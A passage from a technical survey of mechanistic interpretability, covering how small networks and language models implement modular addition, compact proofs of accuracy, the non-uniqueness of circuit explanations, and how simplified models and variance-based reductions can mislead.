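Some of Chughtai and colleagues' results also count against a universal account. They trained networks on seven groups and measured the loss after removing everything except the terms in their algorithm. For permutations of five objects, the loss fell. For transformers trained on addition modulo 113, it rose from 2.67 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.021, and for addition modulo 118 from 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.255. These are averages over four runs, so one bad run could have caused most of the increase. Still, the results don't support the claim that the algorithm's terms alone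 preserve performance in every group.

### Approximate cosets

McCracken and colleagues try to unite the clock, the pizza and the coset circuit in one abstract algorithm modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, for example, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 together identify each whole number from 0 to 90. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. A network could therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 and combining the results.

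A prime modulus has no such factors, so McCracken and colleagues replace exact cosets with approximate ones. An approximate coset is a set of numbers that lie close together on the circle for one frequency. With p = 7 and frequency 2, the numbers appear around the circle in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. A wave that peaks at 0 is positive only at 3, 0 and 4, so a ReLU neuron with this input switches on for those three numbers. Each frequency groups the numbers differently, and the output layer finds the answer that the groups have in common.

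The account was tested by replacing neurons with pure waves in networks with one to four hidden layers. Accuracy stayed at 100% in a large share of settings. In deeper transformers, waves in a+b were also needed for neurons after the first layer. For addition modulo 66, the networks tended to use frequencies that share a factor with 66, for which exact cosets exist.

They also prove how many frequencies a network needs for a useful margin. Suppose it adds m waves in a+b−c at frequencies chosen at random for modulus n. With probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every other by more than δm if

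$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

For n = 113, four random frequencies are enough to give at least a 50% chance of a margin above 0.4. The number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with n, and the number in the trained networks grew the same way.

These results are stronger evidence that the networks use a few waves than that they use the remainder theorem. Ideal waves can easily pass an accuracy test, as Swaroop's rebuilds showed. McCracken and colleagues also prove that any first-layer neuron of the assumed wave form switches on over an approximate coset, so finding approximate cosets there adds no evidence beyond the fit of the waves. Since the clock and the pizza are both versions of the abstract algorithm, we cannot infer from its success which one a network uses. The extension to all groups is a conjecture, and McCracken and colleagues did not test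 groups between the cyclic groups and the permutation groups.

### How the neurons vote

He and colleagues give a more specific account of how neurons combine their results. In the single-frequency neurons of their two-layer networks, the phase of the output wave is twice the phase φ of the input wave. If the neuron squares its input, its contribution to the logit for c is proportional to

$$\cos^2\!\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\,\bigl[\cos\omega(a+b-c)+2\cos(\omega c+2\varphi)+\cos(\omega(a+b+c)+4\varphi)\bigr].$$

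The first term in the brackets favours the right answer, and the other two depend on the neuron's phase. When many neurons have evenly spread phases, the last two terms cancel, which He and colleagues describe as majority voting. The factor in front does not depend on the phase, so voting cannot remove it. Multiplying it by the first term gives

$$\tfrac12\cos\omega(a+b-c)+\tfrac14\cos\omega(2a-c)+\tfrac14\cos\omega(2b-c).$$

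The last two waves, summed over all frequencies, produce the spurious spikes at 2a and 2b in the idealised network. These spikes therefore result from the same dependence on a−b that Zhong and colleagues found in the pizza algorithm.

He and colleagues also replaced ReLU with other functions after training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square, the fourth power and the exponential. It fell to 4.1% when the input was passed through unchanged and to 3.6% with the cube, near the chance level of 4.3% for p = 23. They argue that, because ReLU(x) = ½(x + |x|), the linear terms cancel across neurons with different phases, leaving the absolute value that the pizza algorithm uses.

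With evenly spread phases, the absolute value gives exactly the pizza factor |cos(ω(a−b)/2)|, and the square gives cos²(ω(a−b)/2). The same trained weights can therefore implement two different formulas, both without errors. Accuracy does not distinguish them, but the dependence of the logits on a−b would.

The voting proof assumes neurons that square their input, equal numbers of neurons for every frequency, and balanced phases. The main experiments train on every pair, so there are no unseen pairs to test on. The account fits wide networks that cover all the frequencies better than it fits transformers that use only five.

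### How far the circuit departs from multiplication

Multiplying two complex numbers adds their angles, so step 2 of the clock amounts to complex multiplication. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, measured how closely the transformer with Nanda and colleagues' five key frequencies performs this operation. For each frequency, they kept only the part of the embeddings of a and b at that frequency, changed one input slightly, and recorded the effect on the waves of the same frequency that the MLP sends to the logits.

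If the second input is fixed, complex multiplication rotates and scales the first, so a small circle of inputs remains a circle. Other smooth maps turn it into an ellipse. For a small change ξ, with complex conjugate ξ̄, the output changes by approximately

$$\alpha\xi+\beta\bar\xi,\qquad |\mu|=\frac{|\beta|}{|\alpha|}.$$

This ratio is the Beltrami coefficient μ. Its size is 0 for exact multiplication and 1 when the ellipse collapses to a line. If its size is above 1, the map reverses orientation, like a mirror.

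| Key frequency | Median \|μ\| | Median ratio of the ellipse's axes | Points with reversed orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1.3% |
| 35 | 0.39 | 2.27 | 8.9% |
| 41 | 0.30 | 1.87 | 5.8% |
| 42 | 0.45 | 2.61 | 21.5% |
| 52 | 0.40 | 2.28 | 4.1% |

The network is closer to multiplication at these key frequencies than it was before training, when the median was 0.94. The typical median for 20 random planes in the trained network was 0.70, although three had medians about as low as those at the key frequencies. Across six training runs, including this one, 22 of 30 high-strength frequencies had medians between 0.30 and 0.45, and four had medians above 0.90.

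Fuentes and colleagues consider this consistent with Nanda and colleagues' account, because the transformer only receives 113 points per input, while |μ| describes how it would respond between and around those points. Two maps can agree on all the real inputs and still have different slopes at those inputs.

The third step of the pizza algorithm doubles the angle of the midpoint and leaves its distance from the centre unchanged. This doubles a small circle's width in the direction around the centre but not in the outward direction. The result is an ellipse with an axis ratio of 2, so the predicted |μ| is 1/3. The measured values are close to this, which fits Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' claim that networks with trained attention also work with midpoints.

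The match is not enough to identify the pizza algorithm. The exact pizza map never reverses orientation, and with it the five waves could explain at most 81% of the logit variance, whereas they explain 95% in this transformer. A |μ| of 0 would not have identified the clock algorithm either, because a layer that squared the sum of the two complex inputs would also keep small circles circular. Fuentes and colleagues suggest next measuring networks with fixed and trained attention, which would show whether |μ| can distinguish them.

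So far, |μ| has little connection with how well the network performs. Its median over the five frequencies had already fallen to 0.39 by epoch 1,400, and it was again 0.39 at epoch 40,000. The key frequencies explained under 3% of the variation among each pair's logits at epoch 2,400 and 97% at epoch 40,000. At epoch 9,400, when the network answered about half of the unseen pairs correctly, the rank correlation between |μ| and the right answer's margin was at most 0.026 in absolute value for every key frequency.

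## What can be proved from a partial explanation

All the reconstructions so far leave a residual. Variance explained measures only its average size, so the residual could still be large enough on a few inputs to change the answer.

Running all 12,769 inputs through Nanda and colleagues' transformer gives its exact accuracy without any explanation, but this becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose using an explanation to guarantee a level of accuracy with less computation, which they call a compact proof. A program computes a lower bound on accuracy from the network's weights, and they prove mathematically that the program never overstates the accuracy, whatever network it is given. A better explanation should let the program skip more computation without weakening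 the bound.

### Margin and distance

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, build such a proof in four steps.

1. Use the explanation to construct an idealised version of the network.
2. For each input, find a lower bound on the idealised margin, which is the amount by which the right answer's logit exceeds the highest wrong one.
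3. Find an upper bound on the distance between the idealised logits and the real ones.
4. Certify the input if the margin exceeds the distance. The share of certified inputs is a lower bound on the real network's accuracy.

Write f for the real logits, f̃ for the idealised ones and r for the right answer. Then

$$\text{distance}=\tilde f(r)-f(r)+\max_{c\neq r}\bigl|\tilde f(c)-f(c)\bigr|.$$

The distance is the drop in the right answer's logit plus the largest change in any wrong answer's logit. The real margin is therefore at least the idealised margin minus the distance. For example, if the idealised network gives the right answer a logit of 4 and every other answer 0, its margin is 4, and the real margin is at least 4 minus the distance.

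| | Right answer | One wrong answer | Other wrong answers | Distance | Real margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Network B | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | −1 |
| Network C | 2 | −3 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

The proof certifies network A, because a distance of 3 cannot overturn a margin of 4. It certifies neither B nor C. B gives the wrong answer, but C gives the right one by a wide margin, because its residual happens to lower a wrong answer's score. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that either the network or the explanation is wrong. The proof could fail even for network A, because the researcher has only an upper bound on the distance, and that bound might be 5 when the true distance is 3.

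A network can have a small average residual and still behave like B on some inputs. Suppose a network with 113 possible answers matches the idealised logits exactly on 99% of its inputs and behaves like B on the rest. The average distance is only 0.05, and the idealised version explains 99.2% of the variance in the logits, but the network gets 1% of its inputs wrong.

Wu and colleagues also require the program to remain valid when the explanation is false, so that a wrong explanation leads to a weak bound instead of a false guarantee. Asserting that the network is accurate therefore can't produce a high bound.

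### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested the method on 151 transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one attention head and no MLP. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and the networks get 99.92% of them right on average.

The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. In these networks, attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time a number increases by one. Given 50, 49, 49 and 49, the head therefore puts about 53% of its attention on the 50. This pattern is reconstructed from only the strongest component of the matrix of attention scores, which is about 620 times as large as the next one.

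Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of the proof that rely on the explanation to different degrees. For some of them, the table gives the approximate number of arithmetic operations and the average accuracy they guarantee.

| Method | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Bound parts of the network separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
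| The same, without adjusting for shared terms | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Also simplify the attention scores and the direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the errors | 2²² | 0.0003% |

The second method uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. It checks only sequences that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. If the network is right on all such sequences made from the numbers in a longer mixture, the researchers can prove it is right on the mixture too. The proof takes about one four-millionth of the computation needed to run every input, and the guaranteed accuracy falls by less than five percentage points.

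The methods that need less computation find the worst case for each part of the network separately, so their total can combine situations that never occur together. Suppose one part adds y to the margin and another subtracts the same y, where y lies between 0 and 10. The two always cancel, but adding their separate worst cases gives 0 − 10 = −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this underestimate by moving the average effect of y from one part to the other before taking the worst cases, which raises the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

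The last two rows of the table use the same simplified version of the network but bound its errors differently. The guarantee falls from 61% to almost nothing, so a low bound may reflect the choice of proof more than the quality of the explanation.

The quality of the explanation also affects the proof. Among proofs of the same type, Gross and colleagues found tighter bounds for networks whose attention scores were closer to a single component. In the type with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound. They also found that proofs that left fewer free numbers unexplained tended to be shorter. However, the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights into the networks.

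### Errors without a known structure

The total effect of many small errors is hard to bound when nobody knows how they combine. Suppose 100 errors of size 0.1 affect a logit. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 1. But if the proof can't rule out that they all have the same sign, it has to allow for a total of 10, which would overturn a margin of 4.

The problem gets worse when a network multiplies matrices, because one matrix can amplify an error in another. Gross and colleagues tried to simplify each of the matrices behind the attention scores before multiplying them. The worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became trivial. They avoided this by simplifying the product instead, but could not explain why the separate errors don't build up.

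They suspect that often no short explanation exists. If so, the difficulty would grow with the number of layers, even if someone had correctly identified the network's main mechanism. As one alternative, they suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic estimates of how errors typically behave, though these would not rule out rare failures.

### ReLU neurons as an integral

Neurons are harder to simplify than attention scores, because a researcher can't merge the matrices on either side of a ReLU. Zhong and colleagues checked that the neurons in their fixed-attention transformer double the midpoint's angle by running every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, instead explain the doubling from the weights. They studied one such transformer with p = 59 in detail and confirmed the results on another 150.

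In each neuron, the phase of the output wave is almost exactly twice the phase φ of the input wave, as He and colleagues later found in their two-layer networks. The phases at each frequency are also spread roughly evenly around the circle. With ω = 2πk/p, the neurons' combined output then approximates the integral

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\operatorname{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\omega(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(\omega c+2\varphi)\,d\varphi=\tfrac23\cos\omega(a+b-c).$$

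The right-hand side is the wave that the algorithm needs. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve. The neuron's phase determines where to measure the rectangle's height, and its weights determine the width. The pizza's dependence on a−b is a separate factor that is the same for every neuron at that frequency.

The integral also gives a bound on the error. After Yip and colleagues remove a linear part that they can handle exactly, the slope of the remaining curve is at most 2. Within a rectangle, the curve can therefore differ from the measured height by at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. Adding up these maximum errors requires only the phases and widths, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of neurons and does not depend on the number of input pairs. Yip and colleagues call the bound non-vacuous if the error is smaller than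 the average size of the integral, and obtain such bounds for their trained networks.

A simplified case illustrates how much such a bound can overstate the error. For one frequency, the average gap between phases was 0.054 radians, which corresponds to about 116 neurons. If their phases were evenly spaced and their weights equal, the bound would be 0.17, or about 40% of the integral's average size of 0.42. The actual error would be at most about 0.0005, because the errors in different rectangles nearly cancel. In the trained network the gaps are uneven, so both the bound and the error would be larger.

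The bound supports the account of how the neurons double the angle, but it does not by itself guarantee any level of accuracy for the whole network. Yip and colleagues also argue that the logits of some pizza networks look closer to the clock formula because of the extra waves Zhong and colleagues found at twice each main frequency. A network can therefore have pizza-like neurons even when its logits fit the clock formula. This explanation does not apply directly to Nanda and colleagues' transformer, where none of the five key frequencies is twice another.

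### A proof for the group networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks to combine permutations of five objects and used compact proofs to test the competing accounts of how such networks do it. In every network, each neuron's weights fit a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, and were roughly constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had. But neither observation specifies how the neurons work together.

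The structure that both accounts missed is a finite set of vectors that the representation's matrices only rearrange. For the standard representation, there are five such vectors, one for each place an object can occupy. Projecting them onto a line assigns a number v to each place. The network then needs 25 groups of neurons, one for each combination of two vectors, and all of them must use the same line. Up to scale and a constant, the score for a candidate c becomes

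$$\text{score}(c)=-\tfrac12\sum_{j=1}^{5}\left|v_j-v_{\pi(j)}\right|,\qquad \pi=a^{-1}cb^{-1}.$$

For the right answer, c = ab, π leaves every place unchanged and the score is 0. Any other answer moves at least two places, so its score is negative if the five numbers are all different. The margin then equals the smallest difference between any two of them.

The score depends on a, b and c only through π, so changing a and b only changes which candidate gets which score. The margin is therefore the same for all 14,400 input pairs, and Wu and colleagues can find it by running the idealised network once. They then use the weights to bound the distance between the idealised network and the real one.

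The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. The computation needed to run every input grows with the cube of the number of permutations, while the computation needed for the proof grows with the square, so the saving would be larger for larger groups.

The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and guaranteed nothing for most of the others. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that 45 of the 100 networks depart from the explanation. In some, the neurons do not all use the same line, and these networks have higher loss and larger weights. In others, some combinations of vectors have no neurons. The average guarantee was 91.7% for the 55 networks with neither departure. About ten of them fell short of 95%, so the bound can be weak even when inspection finds nothing wrong.

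A proof based on the coset account gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network. The idealised networks in the proof had positive margins, but the real networks were too far from them for the proof to guarantee any accuracy. Wu and colleagues could not get a non-vacuous bound from either earlier explanation alone. They attribute the coset result to gaps in the account, which leaves open many choices of weights, but concede that their worst-case assumptions may have been too pessimistic. The failed proof therefore does not refute the coset observations, which hold in all the networks.

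The new account also explains a result that the proofs did not use. Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one of the same dimension. The smallest set of vectors has 5 members for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so complete circuits need at least 25 and 100 neurons respectively. The order in which networks favour this group's representations follows the size of these sets, not the dimension.

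Stander and colleagues used interventions to support the coset account. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which that account cannot be true, and the results went in the same direction. They conclude that an intervention can be strong evidence against an explanation but may be only weak evidence for it. They also conclude that a tight compact proof is strong evidence for an explanation, while a failed one is weak evidence against it.

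### How many explanations pass the same tests

A successful proof doesn't show that the explanation is the only one that would work. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

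They first found 85 circuits that still gave every correct answer after the rest of the network was removed. For each circuit, they then tried to describe every neuron as a logic gate by dividing its activations into a low range and a high range. For example, a neuron that adds the two inputs has an activation of 0, 1 or 2, so it computes OR if 1 counts as high and AND if 1 counts as low. Other neurons in the circuit rule out some of these descriptions, but an average of 535.8 consistent combinations of descriptions remained per circuit.

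Méloux and colleagues also searched in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for its variables in the network. This approach comes from causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes as a common language for mechanistic interpretability. The researcher matches each variable in the algorithm to a part of the network, then performs interchange interventions, which replace a part's value with its value on another input. The match is perfect if every replacement has the same effect on the network's output as the corresponding replacement has on the algorithm's output. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

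As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced its answers.

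Part of this abundance arises because the circuit test is easy to pass. The p = 7 network with three equal frequencies would have seven perfect circuits by the same standard, because every non-empty subset of its frequencies gives all the right answers. These circuits are compatible if each is only claimed to be sufficient, but they conflict if each is claimed to be the full set of components that the network uses. However, the 159 matches passed an intervention test, so the ambiguity is not limited to tests of sufficiency.

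Choosing the simplest explanation would reduce the number of candidates, but Méloux and colleagues report that this did not single out one in their experiments. They also question whether one extra neuron is enough reason to reject an entirely different algorithm.

### Causal abstraction with unrestricted maps

The number of possible matches also depends on which translations a researcher allows between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Most studies allow only linear ones, such as a rotation of the activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a restriction, and under four further assumptions, any algorithm for a task perfectly matches any network that solves it.

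- The possible inputs are countable.
- Every input produces different activations at every layer.
- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

Because the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute the value the algorithm's variable should have and store it in separate coordinates. When the researcher replaces that value, the reverse map can produce activations that make the network give the output the algorithm predicts. The match then depends on computation in the map that the network itself may never perform.

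The theorem does not guarantee that a researcher can find such a map from limited data, but Sutter and colleagues often could. They tested Pythia language models on a task in which one of two people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm they tested uses one variable, the order in which the names appear. With nonlinear maps, randomly initialised models matched it in 100% of interchange interventions, although they had not been trained. The researchers also found matches in the two smallest trained models, which cannot do the task.

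The researchers got these results on sentences they had not used to fit the map, but which contained the same names as the fitting data. When the names differed between fitting and testing, the match failed. A map can therefore pass an ordinary held-out test by memorising something that the fitting and test data share.

With linear maps, the match in a larger Pythia model improved during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to think this supports linear representations, but say they cannot formally justify the inference. The linear match was sometimes better than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may add some ability to do the task.

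This problem is less severe for the modular addition networks, because the Fourier transform is a fixed linear map that no one fits to the algorithm's answers. A compact proof also offers some protection, because a proof that has to check a complicated map separately for every input will be no shorter than running the network. However, more than one explanation could still have a short proof.

### Descriptions at different levels

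Some of these explanations may be compatible. Sun and Toneva (2026) argue in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that an interpretation always depends on a chosen level of abstraction, meaning the set of variables it uses. Interpretations range from "the network adds a and b modulo p", which has a single variable and is true of every network that does the task, to a complete list of the weights, which is true of only one network.

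A description between these extremes could be that a network places numbers on circles and compares waves in a+b with each candidate answer. This fits both the clock and the pizza. A more detailed description would include how the network produces the waves, which differs between the two. So the question of whether two networks use the same algorithm has no answer until someone specifies how much detail must match.

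Sun and Toneva call two interpretations equivalent if the same networks implement both. They estimate equivalence without describing either algorithm, by comparing the internal representations of many variants of each network. They tested the method on six handwritten algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 transformers for each algorithm. On a scale from 0 to 1, the four algorithms that sort the list had an average similarity of 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the two that count. The method detected a broad similarity among the sorting algorithms, even though they differ in detail.

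For language models, they produced the variants by changing components outside the circuits that earlier studies had identified. The comparison therefore depends on those circuits being right, and Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that a network may have many equally good circuits.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that several explanations can be correct at once. Philosophers of science have argued that explanations with different purposes or levels of detail can coexist, and the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics make the same predictions. For someone who only wants to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets them do so reliably may be good enough.

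The reply works best for descriptions at different levels, such as the general and detailed accounts of modular addition. It is less convincing for the XOR networks, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and the same kind of simplification. Two such explanations can agree on every test so far but predict different results for another intervention. For example, if the neuron that adds its two inputs computes OR, changing its activation from 1 to 2 should make no difference to later neurons, because both values count as high. If it computes AND, the same change turns a low value into a high one and could alter the output.

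## Missed components when the inputs cannot all be tested

In modular addition, Nanda and colleagues could run their transformer on all 12,769 input pairs. If a reconstruction left out something that mattered for only a few pairs, they could find those pairs. Most tasks have far too many inputs for this. Sixteen pairs of brackets can nest in about 35 million ways, and if each pair can be any of 20 types, they form about 2 × 10²⁸ different strings. Researchers then have to test a reconstruction on a sample, and they may not notice that it lacks a component with little effect on the sampled inputs.

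### Simplified networks on unfamiliar inputs

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) looked for such omissions in small transformers that predict the next bracket in a string. After `([]`, for example, the next closing bracket has to be `)`, so the network must find the most recent bracket still open. The training set had 200,000 strings with 20 bracket types, nested up to 10 deep.

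The networks have two layers with one attention head each. The first layer appears to compute the depth at each position, which is the number of brackets still open. The second attends to the most recent opening bracket at the same depth. To do this, it compares a list of 32 values for the current position (the query) with a similar list for each earlier position (the key). Friedman and colleagues simplified this second step in three ways.

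- **Dimensionality reduction.** They collected keys and queries from 1,000 training strings, found the directions that account for most of the variation, and kept only the first few.
- **Clustering.** They sorted the keys and queries into groups and replaced each one with the average of its group.
- **One-hot attention.** They put all the attention on the position with the highest score. This method uses no data.

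They then compared each simplified network with the original on closing brackets at least 10 positions away from their partners.

| Test strings | Accuracy of the original | Reduced or clustered version | One-hot version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar arrangement, different bracket types | 100% | Close match | Close match |
| New arrangement | Nearly 100% | Considerably worse match | Close match |
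| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% | Less accurate than the original | Slightly more accurate than the original |

On familiar arrangements, four of the 32 dimensions were enough to give the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time. On new arrangements, the original still gave almost perfect answers, but the reduced version often did not.

The reduced version mainly preserves whether a depth is odd or even, and its attention tends to miss the right position by an even number of places. In a string nested at most two deep, knowing whether the depth is odd or even is enough to identify it. In a deeper string such as `([{}]`, the next closing bracket should be `)`, but the most recent opening bracket at an odd depth is `{`. A network that could only distinguish odd depths from even ones would therefore predict `}`.

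An ordinary random sample would have exposed this failure. Friedman and colleagues also tested new strings from the training distribution, almost all of which had new arrangements, and got nearly the same results as for long strings with new arrangements. The familiar test strings were unusually easy, with at most 30 brackets each. The 1,000 strings used to find the main directions also came from the training distribution, so they should have included arrangements like those the reduced version fails on. The information the reduced version lacked was probably present in those strings but accounted for too little of the variation to be kept.

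Deeper nesting is harder to anticipate because no sample from the training distribution contains it. The version reduced to eight dimensions did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original network often succeeded. A researcher who relied on the reduced version would underestimate how well the network generalises.

One-hot attention leads to the opposite mistake, overestimating the network on deep strings. In these strings, the original network sometimes gives the right bracket more attention than any other bracket but still answers incorrectly because the rest of its attention is spread over other brackets. Suppose the right bracket gets 40% and three brackets of another type get 20% each. The network may choose the other type, which has 60% in total, while the one-hot version picks the right bracket. The one-hot version matched the original on every other test, so those tests would not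 reveal the problem.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger transformers that predict the next character in Java functions. They reduced the number of dimensions in the keys and queries of one attention head at a time, then counted how often the network still made the same prediction, including only characters that the original network had predicted correctly. Agreement was lower in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java, however many dimensions they kept.

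The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the function, and most of it came from a single head. When the reduction kept 16 of that head's 64 dimensions, the original and reduced versions agreed on 75% of the characters in these words in Java, but on as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. The head appears to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it. Agreement was already poor in Java, and it still understates how much the network relies on the missing dimensions in unfamiliar languages.

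Not every new kind of input produced a gap. Java functions with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, perhaps because the surrounding code also indicates which bracket comes next. In a task that translates instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, neither did new combinations with the verb "jump", and longer sequences showed only a small one. Each of these experiments simplified a single head or layer, so simplifying a whole circuit could have a larger effect.

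### Why variance does not measure importance

Dimensionality reduction keeps the directions along which activations vary most. How much a direction matters also depends on how much later weights amplify it. Suppose a layer passes on two independent features, u and v, each of which is +1 or −1. It stores them as x₁ = 10u and x₂ = v, and the next layer computes the outputs x₁ and 10x₂. Both outputs are either +10 or −10, so the two features have equally large effects. But x₁ has a variance of 100 and x₂ has a variance of 1. Keeping only x₁ explains 99% of the variance and removes all information about v.

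More generally, if activations have variance σ² along a direction d, and g is the gradient of a logit (how fast it changes as each activation changes), the variance this direction produces in the logit is approximately

$$(g\cdot d)^2\,\sigma^2.$$

Principal component analysis ranks directions by σ² alone, so it can discard a direction with a small σ² and a large effect, or keep one with a large σ² that has no effect on later layers.

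Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found this pattern in trained networks. They trained a four-layer network with 32 binary inputs to answer an easy question, whether a particular input was 1, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to answer both perfectly on unseen inputs, but the answer to the easy question accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer than the answer to the hard one.

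When they kept only the first two principal components of that layer, the network still answered the easy question perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four. Removing the top components instead damaged the easy feature more than the hard one. A plot of the first two components shows two clean clusters, one for each answer to the easy question, and no sign that the network computes anything else.

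Lampinen and colleagues tested the effect of each feature directly by estimating how the activations differ when the feature is present or absent, then shifting the activations along that difference. These shifts could reverse every answer to one question without changing any answer to the other, and a smaller shift was enough for the hard feature. Similarly, in the example with u and v, reversing v takes a shift of just over 1, compared with just over 10 for u.

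Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still had more variance. Frequency also matters. A feature present in 10% of the training examples had less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them. These biases have no simple correction. In one image experiment, networks with direct connections between layers learned colour more quickly than shape but represented shape with more variance.

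Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the same bias may explain the failures in the bracket networks, if the finer distinctions between depths are harder to compute and so account for less variance. Interventions can reveal a low-variance component, but only if the test includes inputs that the component affects. If it affects one input in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of including none of them. Ablating the component would then appear to do no harm.

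### Waves in a language model's outputs

Researchers can test a language model on every sum of two numbers below 100, but not on every way of asking for a sum. The model may also use the same representation of numbers for other calculations. Three groups have proposed explanations of how such models add, each based on different components.

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it further on sums of numbers up to 260, after which it answered 99.7% of held-out questions correctly. They applied the model's final map directly to the output of each attention and MLP layer to see which answers that layer made more likely, then took a Fourier transform over the possible answers, from 0 to 520.

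The strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave of period 2 separates even answers from odd ones, and a wave of period 10 favours answers with a particular last digit. Longer waves favour numbers of roughly the right size. For 15 + 93, the long waves narrow the answer down to numbers near 108, and the short waves pick out 108 itself.

Zhou and colleagues tested this division by removing all the waves on one side of a cutoff at a period of about 10.4.

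| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% correct | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without long waves in the MLPs, the model typically missed by 10, 50 or 100 but got the last digit right. Without short waves in attention, it missed by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly determines its last digit.

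They report no comparison with random sets of the same size, and the two sets contain about 50 long frequencies and 210 short ones. The unequal sizes strengthen the result for the MLPs, because removing the smaller set did far more damage. For attention, removing the larger set did more damage, so its size could explain some of the difference.

The last column also shows why ablating one part at a time can mislead. Removing short waves causes a drop of 21 percentage points when they are removed only from attention, less than two when only from the MLPs, and 73 when from both. The short waves in the MLPs are therefore useful mainly when those in attention are missing.

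The long and short waves together include every frequency, so the ablations compare two parts of a complete description. They don't measure how much of the model's accuracy comes from the few periods that stand out. Zhou and colleagues show that the five strongest waves are enough to pick the right answer, but they show this for only one sum, 15 + 93.

Two further experiments are suggestive. GPT-2-small reached only 54% accuracy when trained on addition from scratch, but 100% when it started with number embeddings from a pretrained model. Those embeddings contain waves of the same periods, but they also contain everything else the pretrained model had learned about the numbers. Two other models, GPT-J and Phi-2, had similar waves in their outputs when prompted with worked examples. The researchers did not ablate these waves, so the evidence shows only that they are present.

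### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested the representation of the numbers themselves. They used three models without further training: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. These answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the sums of two numbers below 100 correctly. The proposed components of the activation for a number a are nine functions,

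$$a,\qquad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\qquad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T=2,5,10,100.$$

The waves place the numbers on circles, and the linear term stretches the circles into a helix. (The sine with period 2 is zero at every whole number, so only eight of the functions do anything.)

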